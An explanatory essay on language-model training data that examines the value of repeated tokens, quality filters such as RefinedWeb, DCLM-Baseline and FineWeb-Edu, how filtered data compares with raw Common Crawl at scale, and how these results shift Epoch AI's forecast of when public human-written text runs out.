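*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 400 models on parts of C4, some of them for hundreds of epochs. The largest model had 8.7 billion parameters and was trained on 178 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher when it made four passes over 44 billion distinct tokens than when all 178 billion were distinct.

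They fitted a formula for the value of repeated text. In units of one pass over fresh text, k passes over the same text are worth

g(k) = 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/15)).

Four passes over the same data are worth 3.7 passes over fresh data, ten are worth 7.8, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. The constant 15 comes from the fit.

Newer measurements show less benefit from heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The older formula gives about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, so their figures may be too pessimistic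 for developers who use it.

Repetition also changes the break-even multiplier. One divided by the retained fraction is the right figure for comparing two stocks of text, but a developer with a limited budget may not be able to use the whole pool more than once. The same compute would pay for several passes over the filtered part, and those repeats replace much of the discarded text. If the filter keeps a fraction f, and the budget would cover p passes over the whole pool, then

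break-even multiplier = g(p) / (f × g(p/f)).

The table gives the result for four filters, using the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues.

| Share kept | Budget for one pass over the pool | Four passes | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.02 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 13% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2.1% | 3.1 | 11 | 48 |

A filter that keeps a tenth of the text therefore needs a multiplier of only 1.3 to be worthwhile for a developer with only enough compute for one pass over the pool, but it needs 10 if compute is no constraint. The first two columns probably understate the multiplier a strict filter needs, because the formula overestimates the value of very heavy repetition. It underestimated the loss of models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 epochs.

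### The same reversal with images

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that filtered data can lose its lead in longer runs, in models that learn to match images with captions. It compared training on 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the 10% whose captions best fit their images, as selected by a popular filter. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on filtered pairs led by 7.5 points on average across 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model trained on all the pairs was ahead. By then it had seen each pair between three and four times, while the other model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

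They explain the reversal with a scaling law for the error y after n samples:

y = a × n^b + d

The exponent b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the model learns. When the researchers ranked the pairs with another filter, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. They assume that b shrinks towards zero by a constant factor with each repetition. In their fit, a model that had seen the best tenth four times gained less from seeing it again than from seeing the fourth-best tenth for the first time. The best share to keep was therefore 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples, 20% up to 350 million and 30% beyond that.

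The numbers of passes don't carry over to text. These models learn by comparing each pair with others, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. Goyal and colleagues point out that the reversal could come much later with a pool ten times as large.

### Ten passes over the best tenth

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared repeating filtered text with filtering less strictly in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They trained models on either one pass over RefinedWeb or ten passes over DCLM-Baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb that DCLM's classifier selects. The largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. DCLM-Baseline gave a higher average score on 22 tasks at every compute budget they tested, as long as they increased the weight decay.

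Adjusting weight decay made a large difference. At the default setting, the largest model scored 55.0 after one pass over fresh DCLM-Baseline text and 48.9 after ten passes over a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 52.3. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes.

Their result agrees with the first column of the table above. The filter needed a multiplier of about 1.3, and its multiplier on Apple's ten benchmarks was about 4.8 for a smaller model. But here too, when the supply of distinct DCLM tokens fell too far below the compute-optimal amount, repeating them gave a worse model than a single pass over RefinedWeb.

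The researchers made only one pass over RefinedWeb in this comparison, so they didn't test what happens when a developer has enough compute to repeat both datasets. Fang and colleagues expect that if text is much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over RefinedWeb will beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline. The Stanford researchers tested this situation and also included raw text.

### Five filters against raw Common Crawl

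Mohri and colleagues asked how low a model's loss can go on a given dataset with unlimited compute. For each dataset, they varied the model's size and the length of training until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. They couldn't do this with all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's raw pool, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. The models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

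They applied five filters to the smallest sample, using DCLM's own code. The last column of the table gives the break-even multiplier for unlimited compute.

| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with at least two uses of common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million | 2.0 |
| Repetition | Those without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million | 2.2 |
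| English | Those a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 million | 3.5 |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass all of these rules and some similar ones | 13% | 87 million | 7.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages without duplicates that score highest with DCLM's classifier | 2.1% | 14 million | 48 |

The main measure was the average loss on held-out text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. All three are clean English text, which should favour the filters. At low compute, the raw sample gave the highest loss of the six datasets. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the raw sample than when trained on any filtered version. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text.

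It is especially surprising that large models predicted English text better when trained without the English filter, which removes nearly three-quarters of the tokens, presumably most of them in other languages.

The comparison with DCLM-Baseline looks unfair because 14 million tokens is very little text for a model with a billion parameters, so the researchers repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. A large enough model, trained for long enough, still did better on the raw sample.

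This sets an upper limit on what a filtered token is worth. If 670 million raw tokens beat 100 million DCLM tokens when each set is repeated for as long as it helps, a distinct DCLM token is worth fewer than 6.7 raw ones. By the same reasoning, a RefinedWeb token is worth fewer than 7.7 raw tokens, and a token that passes the stop-word filter is worth fewer than 2. These limits apply to large models with compute to spare, and a filtered token can be worth more in a short run.

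### Where the curves cross

Mohri and colleagues studied the crossover point in more detail for RefinedWeb. They define it as the shortest training run in which the raw-text model gets below the lowest loss that a RefinedWeb model of the same size reaches at any training length. The table gives their results for the 1-billion-parameter model. The figures for training tokens and compute are calculated from the rounded number of passes.

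| Raw sample | RefinedWeb part | Passes over the raw sample at the crossover | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 87 million | about 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10^18 FLOPs |
| 2 billion | 260 million | about 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 FLOPs |
| 10 billion | 1.3 billion | about 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 FLOPs |

A sample 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training before raw text gave better results than filtered text. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data to reach that point. The 80-million-parameter model reached it on the smallest sample, but its projected curves for the largest sample never met. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on raw text than on text from the four looser filters.

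Past the crossover, a developer can no longer use a token multiplier to choose a dataset. Suppose one RefinedWeb token is worth three raw tokens in a short run. That ratio remains correct for the short run, but past the crossover, the model trained on raw text has a lower loss than any number of passes over the same RefinedWeb text could achieve, so no ratio can be calculated.

The work on repeated tokens suggests why the crossover comes sooner for large models. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repeating text, compared with training on as many fresh tokens, grows almost in proportion to

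z = (k − 1) × N / U,

where k is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. A long run on T tokens makes T/U passes, so z is roughly TN/U². A filter that keeps 13% of the text makes U 7.7 times smaller and z about 59 times larger. This penalty grows with model size. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

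### Why junk does so little harm

Scarcity explains why filtered text runs out, but it doesn't explain why raw text is safe to train on. Mohri and colleagues think a large enough model can learn to handle bad pages separately from good ones. They illustrate the idea with a linear model that can represent r independent patterns. When it learns several tasks whose inputs never overlap, its lowest possible error is

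noise + Σ σ_j², summed over j > r,

where σ_1, σ_2 and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. A small model has to leave out some patterns, so junk can displace useful ones. Once r is large enough to cover them all, the sum is zero and junk costs nothing. This simple model assumes unlimited data, so it shows only that the explanation is possible.

The researchers also added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. One was random strings of letters arranged like words, and the other was additional web pages with their words in random order. Both made the smallest model worse, but the damage shrank as models grew. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when the shuffled text outnumbered the normal text by eight to one. The researchers expected that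 mixture to improve the model too with longer training.

Shuffled pages may help because they still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". They may also help by making it harder for the model to memorise the repeated text. Adding a small amount of random strings improved the results slightly, which suggests that this second effect exists. In most cases, however, random strings only came close to matching the original sample, so the word associations in the shuffled pages probably mattered too.

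If the raw text's advantage comes mainly from useful information in the discarded pages, nothing else can fully replace them. If it comes mainly from preventing memorisation, a developer could get some of the same benefit from stronger weight decay or from rewritten text. Mohri and colleagues had already tuned the weight decay for each model, but they acknowledge that synthetic text might be strictly better than raw text if raw text mainly prevents memorisation.

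False information is a different problem, because a model may learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if that claim appears often in its training data. To see how common false information is, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages about certain MMLU questions and had GPT5-mini classify them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0.

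They also derived how much a filter could help in such cases. If all relevant pages count equally and 94% support the correct answer, as in astronomy, even a perfect filter lowers the loss on that answer by only about 0.07. The check was brief and covered only four subjects with distinctive keywords, so it can't rule out more misinformation elsewhere.

### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

Mohri and colleagues fitted two lines relating the size of the pool to the compute at which raw text overtakes RefinedWeb, then extended them to the full 240 trillion tokens. One line assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio they take from DeepSeek V4, and the other assumes four passes over the pool. On both lines, the projected crossover is near 10^30 FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current training runs, which they estimate at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. They also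 cite a forecast of runs of 10^29 FLOPs by 2030.

The two lines match on compute but describe very different training runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10^30 FLOPs would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 10,000 trillion tokens, or 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Chai and Xiong's formula puts repeated tokens at half value after 12 or 13 passes at 600 tokens per parameter, far fewer than 42. Both lines use the same measured crossovers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

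Those measurements cover a very small part of the range. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. The longest runs took two to three days on a machine with eight H200 chips, which can perform at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs in that time. The projection therefore extrapolates to several hundred million times as much compute. The researchers report an R² above 0.99 for the fits, but each line has at most five points, one per model size. Some crossovers were extrapolated from runs that stopped before reaching them.

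The rise from 6 × 10^20 FLOPs for 10 billion tokens to 10^30 for 240 trillion implies that compute grows roughly as pool size to the power 2.1. Changing that exponent by 0.1 would move the crossover by only a factor of about 2.7. The bigger uncertainty is whether a single power law holds over so wide a range. Apple's filtering-rate law gave a similar figure for RefinedWeb, but that pool was already cleaned, so the match is a coincidence.

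The crossover could also come later on benchmarks than on loss, because filters often help more with exam questions than with general prediction. Mohri and colleagues tested PIQA, ARC-Easy and Social IQA, where the trends were roughly the same but much noisier. They didn't report scores on MMLU, where DCLM's filter had its largest lead in Apple's tests.

Small random samples also contain few duplicates. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much of the crawl. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on two 138-billion-token samples of DCLM-Baseline. Training on an ordinary random sample gave an average score of 44.4, while training on a sample that preserved the dataset's full level of duplication gave 34.1.

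We can't tell whether duplicates bias the Stanford projection towards filtered or unfiltered data. RefinedWeb had fewer duplicates than DCLM-Baseline, which suggests that DCLM-Baseline's classifier favours pages that recur. Strictly filtered datasets may therefore have fewer distinct tokens at full scale than their size implies. But the raw crawl may also contain many copies of the same spam, and a small sample would not show this repetition.

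Another limitation is that all the text dates from before 2023. Newer crawls contain more text written by language models, and the researchers don't know whether that would help or hurt.

### Between no filter and a strict one

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest later test. The researchers trained models with 80 million active parameters on either one pass over raw text from DCLM's pool or 32 passes over a much smaller amount of the filtered DCLM-Baseline. The single pass gave the lower loss, but filtered text was better when both datasets had the same number of passes. The researchers conclude that an intermediate filter would probably beat both extremes.

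This result doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues' finding that ten passes over filtered text beat one pass over a larger dataset. Under the formula for repeated tokens, a filter that keeps 1/32 of the text needs a multiplier of about 2.3 to match one pass over the pool, while a filter that keeps 1/10 needs 1.3. Fang and colleagues also used much larger models and adjusted the weight decay.

Jha and colleagues mainly studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have become the dominant design. Repeating the same text began to harm these models' performance after four passes, compared with eight for ordinary models that use the same number of parameters per token. If this holds at larger scale, developers of mixture-of-experts models would exhaust filtered text sooner, and the crossover would come earlier. Strong dropout, which switches off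 random parts of the model during training, reduced the harm from repetition. Mohri and colleagues trained only ordinary models and warn that mixture-of-experts models may need more careful selection of text.

A developer can also recover discarded text by filtering it differently. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) tests an additional filter on web pages that an existing quality ranking had placed just below the top tier. Models trained on the pages this filter kept had 10.9% lower loss on a set of maths problems, and 13.7% lower loss on two coding benchmarks, than models trained on the top tier without the additional filter. Like the Stanford results, these suggest that standard filters throw away useful pages, but here the gain came from choosing among the discarded pages.

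The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach. The developers found that common filtering rules, at their usual thresholds, removed a lot of good technical writing. They now sort web pages by subject first, filter each subject separately, and use no quality classifier for mathematics.

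## Epoch AI's forecast of when public text runs out

Discarding useful pages does little harm while developers still have plenty of text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power and data used in AI, has estimated how long that will last. Its forecast comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), who rewrote the paper in 2024. According to Epoch AI's summary of the new version, the stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The summary also reports an 80% chance that developers will fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032, meaning that a single training run will be as large as the whole stock.

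### From web pages to effective tokens

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the size of Google's index by comparing how many results Google returns for each of 100 words with how often those words appear in RefinedWeb. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in RefinedWeb and Google returns 250 million results for it, the index has about 250 billion pages. They then converted pages to tokens and adjusted for quality and repetition.

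| Step | Range (95%, except repetition) | Central value | Tokens after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 100 to 1,200 billion | 250 billion | |
| Bytes of text per page | 6,100 to 8,200 | 7,000 | |
| Bytes per token | 2 to 5 | 4 | 510 trillion |
| Share good enough for training | 10% to 40% | 20% | about 100 trillion |
| Gain from repetition | 3 to 5 times | 3.9 | about 400 trillion |

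The last two central values are geometric midpoints of the published ranges. Multiplying the first three gives about 440 trillion, but the paper's simulation uses the whole ranges and gives a median of 510 trillion. The final 400 trillion matches the paper's figure for the stock when developers use it up. Epoch's rounder 300 trillion is well within the uncertainty.

Epoch's quality range is a judgement based on two studies. In RefinedWeb, filtering removed about 30% of the text, not counting duplicates. Another group got its best results by discarding half of a deduplicated crawl, which left 10% of the original text. The Stanford researchers' later figure of 13% for RefinedWeb's rules is within Epoch's range, but DCLM-Baseline is only 1.6% of its raw pool, far below the range. Epoch's usable text is therefore roughly as clean as RefinedWeb, the pool that DCLM's classifier started from.

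Villalobos and colleagues based their range for repetition on results from Muennighoff and colleagues. They read those results as a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times, then lowered the top of the range to 5 because developers rarely train on the same text for many epochs. The formula for repeated tokens gives a gain of 3 after just over three passes and a gain of 5 after between five and six. Newer measurements by Chai and Xiong suggest that five passes give a gain of only about 3 at 20 tokens per parameter, so the true gain may be near the bottom of the range.

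Epoch AI's forecast counts each token that passes the filter as one and each rejected token as zero, and only repetition raises a token's value above one. A kept textbook page therefore adds as much to the stock as a kept forum post of the same length. The supply estimate leaves out the token multipliers from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Apple, and including them might change the projected date.

### When demand catches up

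Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. One projection extends the past growth of training sets. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, dataset size grew 2.4 times a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.0. If the largest datasets have D₀ tokens today and grow g-fold each year, they reach a stock of S tokens after

t = ln(S/D₀) / ln(g) years.

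The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. If they grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, they will reach the full stock of 400 trillion tokens in 4.2 years. That would be in 2028, which is also the paper's median year for full use.

The other projection starts from the compute available for training. At 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, a compute-optimal run with C FLOPs uses

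D = √(20C/6) tokens.

A training run on 400 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOPs. This projection follows the historical trend until about 2030, then slows as compute growth becomes harder to sustain.

Demand grows so fast that large errors in the estimated stock move the date only a little. If the estimate ranges tenfold, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, the date moves by 2.6 years, because demand that grows 2.4 times a year takes that long to increase tenfold.

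The date also depends on how much text developers use to train a model of a given size. Many train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. A model with five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same training compute. That brings the forecast forward by about a year, to 2027. At a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio, Epoch projected that developers would reach full use of the text in 2025.

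Published dataset sizes have so far stayed close to the slower trend. Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both from April 2025. The slower trend, which grows 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion at the start of 2024, gives about 31 trillion for that month. The table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released with it. The larger figure is presumably estimated from training compute, so it is weak evidence that demand has jumped.

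For public text, the disclosed figures don't support the claim by Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, that AI training has already used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). A dataset of 36 trillion tokens is about a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens that are usable by Epoch's midpoint estimate, and some of the 36 trillion may not be web text.

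### How the forecast has changed

Epoch's original forecast was much more pessimistic. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

Epoch AI originally defined high-quality text as a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and human-curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. After the RefinedWeb paper showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, Epoch AI raised its estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text several times increased the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5.

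By the formula for t, going from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, a factor of 30, should have moved the date by 3.9 years at growth of 2.4 times a year. This closely matches the move from 2024 to 2028, though partly by luck, because the researchers also revised their estimate of demand. The fivefold increase from filtered web text accounts for 1.8 of those years.

Filtering has therefore already pushed back Epoch's forecast date once, by letting Epoch count a much larger source of text as usable. The later date didn't come from treating a filtered token as worth several unfiltered ones.

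Later publications have added to the 2024 forecast but have not clearly replaced its date range. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, counting images, video, audio and repeated text. Epoch AI expected electrical power, then chip production, to limit training before data did, and thought runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOPs would likely be feasible by then. A compute-optimal run of that size would use about 800 trillion tokens, twice the 400 trillion in the calculation above, so other media or generated text would have to supply the rest.

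In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, similarly predicted that data won't run out by 2030, "although human-generated text might", and that compute will remain the tighter limit. It estimates that general-purpose training sets have recently grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still cites projections of depletion between 2026 and 2032.

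### What a filter does to the stock

Suppose a pool contains S tokens and a filter keeps a fraction f of them. If each kept token is worth m pool tokens, the kept stock is worth

m × f × S

pool tokens. That is more than the original S only if m exceeds the break-even multiplier, 1/f.

DCLM's filter keeps 10% of its pool, so each kept token must be worth 10 unfiltered tokens for the kept data to match the whole pool. On average, a kept token is worth 1.6 unfiltered tokens in compute-optimal training and 4.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model, which makes the kept data worth about 0.16 and 0.48 of the pool. The kept data is worth 0.86 of the pool on MMLU, where the multiplier of 8.6 is less reliable, and only 0.06 on PIQA, where the multiplier is 0.6. It is worth more than the whole pool only on the two ARC benchmarks and SciQ.

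FineWeb-Edu keeps 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens. Its multiplier on MMLU is above 9.2, so those tokens are worth at least 80% of the full pool and possibly more than all of it. On Common Crawl text, the multiplier was roughly estimated at 0.06, which makes the same tokens worth about 0.5% of the pool. Their estimated value therefore differs by a factor of more than 100 between the two tests.

The result also depends on which pool of tokens we start from. If we start from the 36 trillion tokens FineWeb had before deduplication, FineWeb-Edu's retained fraction is 0.036 and its break-even multiplier is 28. We would then have to measure the multiplier against that larger, dirtier pool too, because we can only combine a retained fraction with a multiplier that has the same baseline.

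If text is scarce, FineWeb-Edu's looser filter looks better than its standard one. It keeps about four times as many tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter models trained on the two versions scored within half a point of each other on MMLU. If those models gain at least 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, as the smaller FineWeb-Edu model did, half a point is equivalent to at most a 1.4-fold increase in tokens. The looser version as a whole would then be worth about three times as much as the standard one. The difference would matter mostly to developers who needed all the available text.

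### Turning a multiplier into years

A token multiplier can delay the date on which text runs out by reducing demand. If developers keep the performance they had planned for each year, a multiplier of m lets them reach it with 1/m as many tokens. The condition for using up the stock becomes

D₀ × g^t / m = S,

and solving for t gives a date that is later by

ln(m) / ln(g) years.

With training datasets growing 2.4 times a year, doubling the value of every token delays the date when public text runs out by about nine and a half months. Multiplying the value by 4.8 delays it by 1.8 years.

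This applies only if the stock stays the same size, but a filter shrinks it, which brings the date forward by ln(1/f)/ln(g) years. The net delay is ln(m × f)/ln(g) years, so the date moves later only if m is above the break-even multiplier. The table gives the net delay for four measurements.

| Filter and test | Delay from the multiplier | Time lost to discarded text | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
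| DCLM, ten benchmarks, compute-optimal | 0.5 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years earlier |
| DCLM, ten benchmarks, 7 billion parameters | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | 0.8 years earlier |
| DCLM, MMLU, 7 billion parameters | 2.5 years | 2.6 years | 0.2 years earlier |
| FineWeb-Edu, MMLU | at least 2.5 years | 2.8 years | at most 0.3 years earlier |

Judging by the average benchmark results, a developer who wanted to make public text last as long as possible would therefore apply neither filter. All the changes are smaller if datasets grow faster. Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes gives a growth rate of 3.7 times a year for language data, and at that rate the net change of 0.8 years becomes 0.6. Growth in the web makes little difference. Villalobos and colleagues assume it grows by up to 10% a year, and growth of 5% would lengthen each delay by about 6%.

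The calculation treats a measured multiplier as an improvement on what developers do now, but it may not be one, because the training sets in Epoch's demand figures have usually been filtered already. If a developer's 10 trillion tokens are as good as DCLM-Baseline, the demand estimate already includes the saving from DCLM's filter. Only curation better than current practice would reduce demand further.

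Improving curation every year would delay the date when public text runs out more than improving it once. If better curation reduced the tokens needed by a factor of 1.2 every year, demand would grow by a factor of 2.0 a year instead of 2.4. Going from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens would then take 5.3 years instead of 4.2. A one-time reduction by a factor of 1.2 would delay the date by only about two and a half months.

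Villalobos and colleagues expected little from data selection. They cite one study in which pruning helped less than tripling the dataset, and another in which it helped as much as a 20% larger dataset. Later filters have achieved larger gains on some benchmarks, but they also discard about nine-tenths of their pools, so the low expectations still hold for the total supply of text.

### Where the savings go

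The delay formula assumes that developers use better data to reach the same performance with fewer tokens. They could instead keep their compute budget and train a better model. The table shows how a multiplier of 4.8 changes demand under each choice, before counting any text the filter discards.

| Developer's choice | Tokens needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the performance target | 1/4.8 as many | 1.8 years |
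| Keep the compute budget and use fewer tokens per parameter | 1/2.2 as many | 0.9 years |
| Keep the compute budget and the same tokens per parameter | As many as before | None |

The middle row assumes that better data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of m, so the token count falls by a factor of √m. Apple's researchers saw no such change in the ratio, which supports the bottom row. If that row is right, better data improves the model but doesn't reduce the amount of text needed.

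Competition gives developers a strong reason to choose the bottom row, and past behaviour suggests that they do. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Developers kept enlarging their training sets rather than using those savings to build equally capable models with less training.

If developers use the whole gain to make models more capable and train only on DCLM's top tenth, public text runs out 2.6 years earlier than it would without the filter. They would probably loosen the filter before then, as Apple's researchers recommend when compute grows.

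### Runs limited by compute and runs limited by data

Whether a developer should worry about discarded text depends on which runs out first, text or compute. In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues model a developer who chooses the model's size, the amount of training text and the price of the model's output to maximise profit. Demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price. They compare the developer's best choices under limits of 100 trillion tokens and 10^27 FLOPs.

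With these limits, a compute-optimal run uses about 58 trillion tokens and leaves 42 trillion unused, so the run is limited by compute. If the developer instead trains a smaller model at five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the same compute would cover 129 trillion tokens. That is more than the supply, so the run is limited by data.

A strict filter is well worth using in the compute-limited run. Keeping the best tenth leaves 10 trillion tokens, which the developer would train on about 5.8 times. By the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, each kept token then has to be worth only about 1.1 unfiltered ones for the filter to help, and DCLM's filter exceeds that even if its tokens are worth only 1.6.

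At 5 × 10^28 FLOPs, where Epoch expects the stock to run out, a compute-optimal run would make about four passes over 100 trillion tokens or about 41 passes over the best tenth. The threshold from the formula is now 2.5. DCLM's compute-optimal multiplier of 1.6 is below that, while its fixed-size multiplier of 4.8 is still above it. The true threshold is probably higher, because the formula overestimates the value of so many passes.

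A developer who has run out of text can also keep improving the model by making it bigger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with 300 trillion tokens, this could add the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, though it would take more compute than compute-optimal scaling would. In the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens has a data penalty of about 0.011 and a size penalty of about 0.013. A bigger model can remove the size penalty but not the data penalty, which limits the gains. Villalobos and colleagues expect progress from this approach to continue at a slowing pace for three to six more years before it levels off.

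Better data would reduce the remaining penalty, so a token multiplier is most valuable in a data-limited run when it doesn't require throwing text away.

### What rewritten text changes

Rewriting adds to the stock instead of shrinking it. With h new tokens for each original one and a token multiplier of m for the mixture, the delay for a fixed performance target is

ln((1 + h) × m) / ln(g) years.

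With the 30% share of rewritten text that Kang and colleagues favour, h is about 0.43. If tokens in the mixture are worth no more than ordinary ones, the stock is fully used about five months later. Taken at face value, the 5- to 10-fold speed-up they reported for one-third rewritten text would delay full use by 2.3 to 3.1 years.

That estimate is almost certainly too high for Epoch's stock. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered text, while Epoch counts only text that has passed a quality filter. Kang and colleagues also had plenty of distinct pages, whereas Epoch reached its figure of 300 trillion tokens by assuming that models will see each page several times.

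The last difference matters because a paraphrase partly replaces a repetition. Suppose developers train once on a page and once on each of four paraphrases, instead of five times on the same page. If each paraphrase is as valuable as fresh text, the page is then worth five fresh pages. Five passes over the original are already worth about 4.5 fresh pages by the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, and about 3 by Chai and Xiong's measurements. The switch would therefore delay the date by between 0.1 and 0.6 years. A longer delay would require paraphrases that are worth more than fresh pages, as DatologyAI's small experiments suggest is possible, or well over four useful paraphrases per page.

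Rewriting would take relatively little compute at this scale. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs to read 100 trillion tokens and write as many new ones. This is less than a ten-thousandth of the 5 × 10^28 FLOPs in the training run where Epoch expects text to run out. The largest runs could therefore use a small amount of spare compute to produce more training text.

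The amount of generated text is also unlikely to be the limit. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. They left generated text out of the stock because the evidence on its value was mixed. Epoch AI wrote at the time that generated text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. The later experiments with rewritten web pages extend the evidence to general text, but only for models with up to 8 billion parameters and training runs of up to a trillion tokens.
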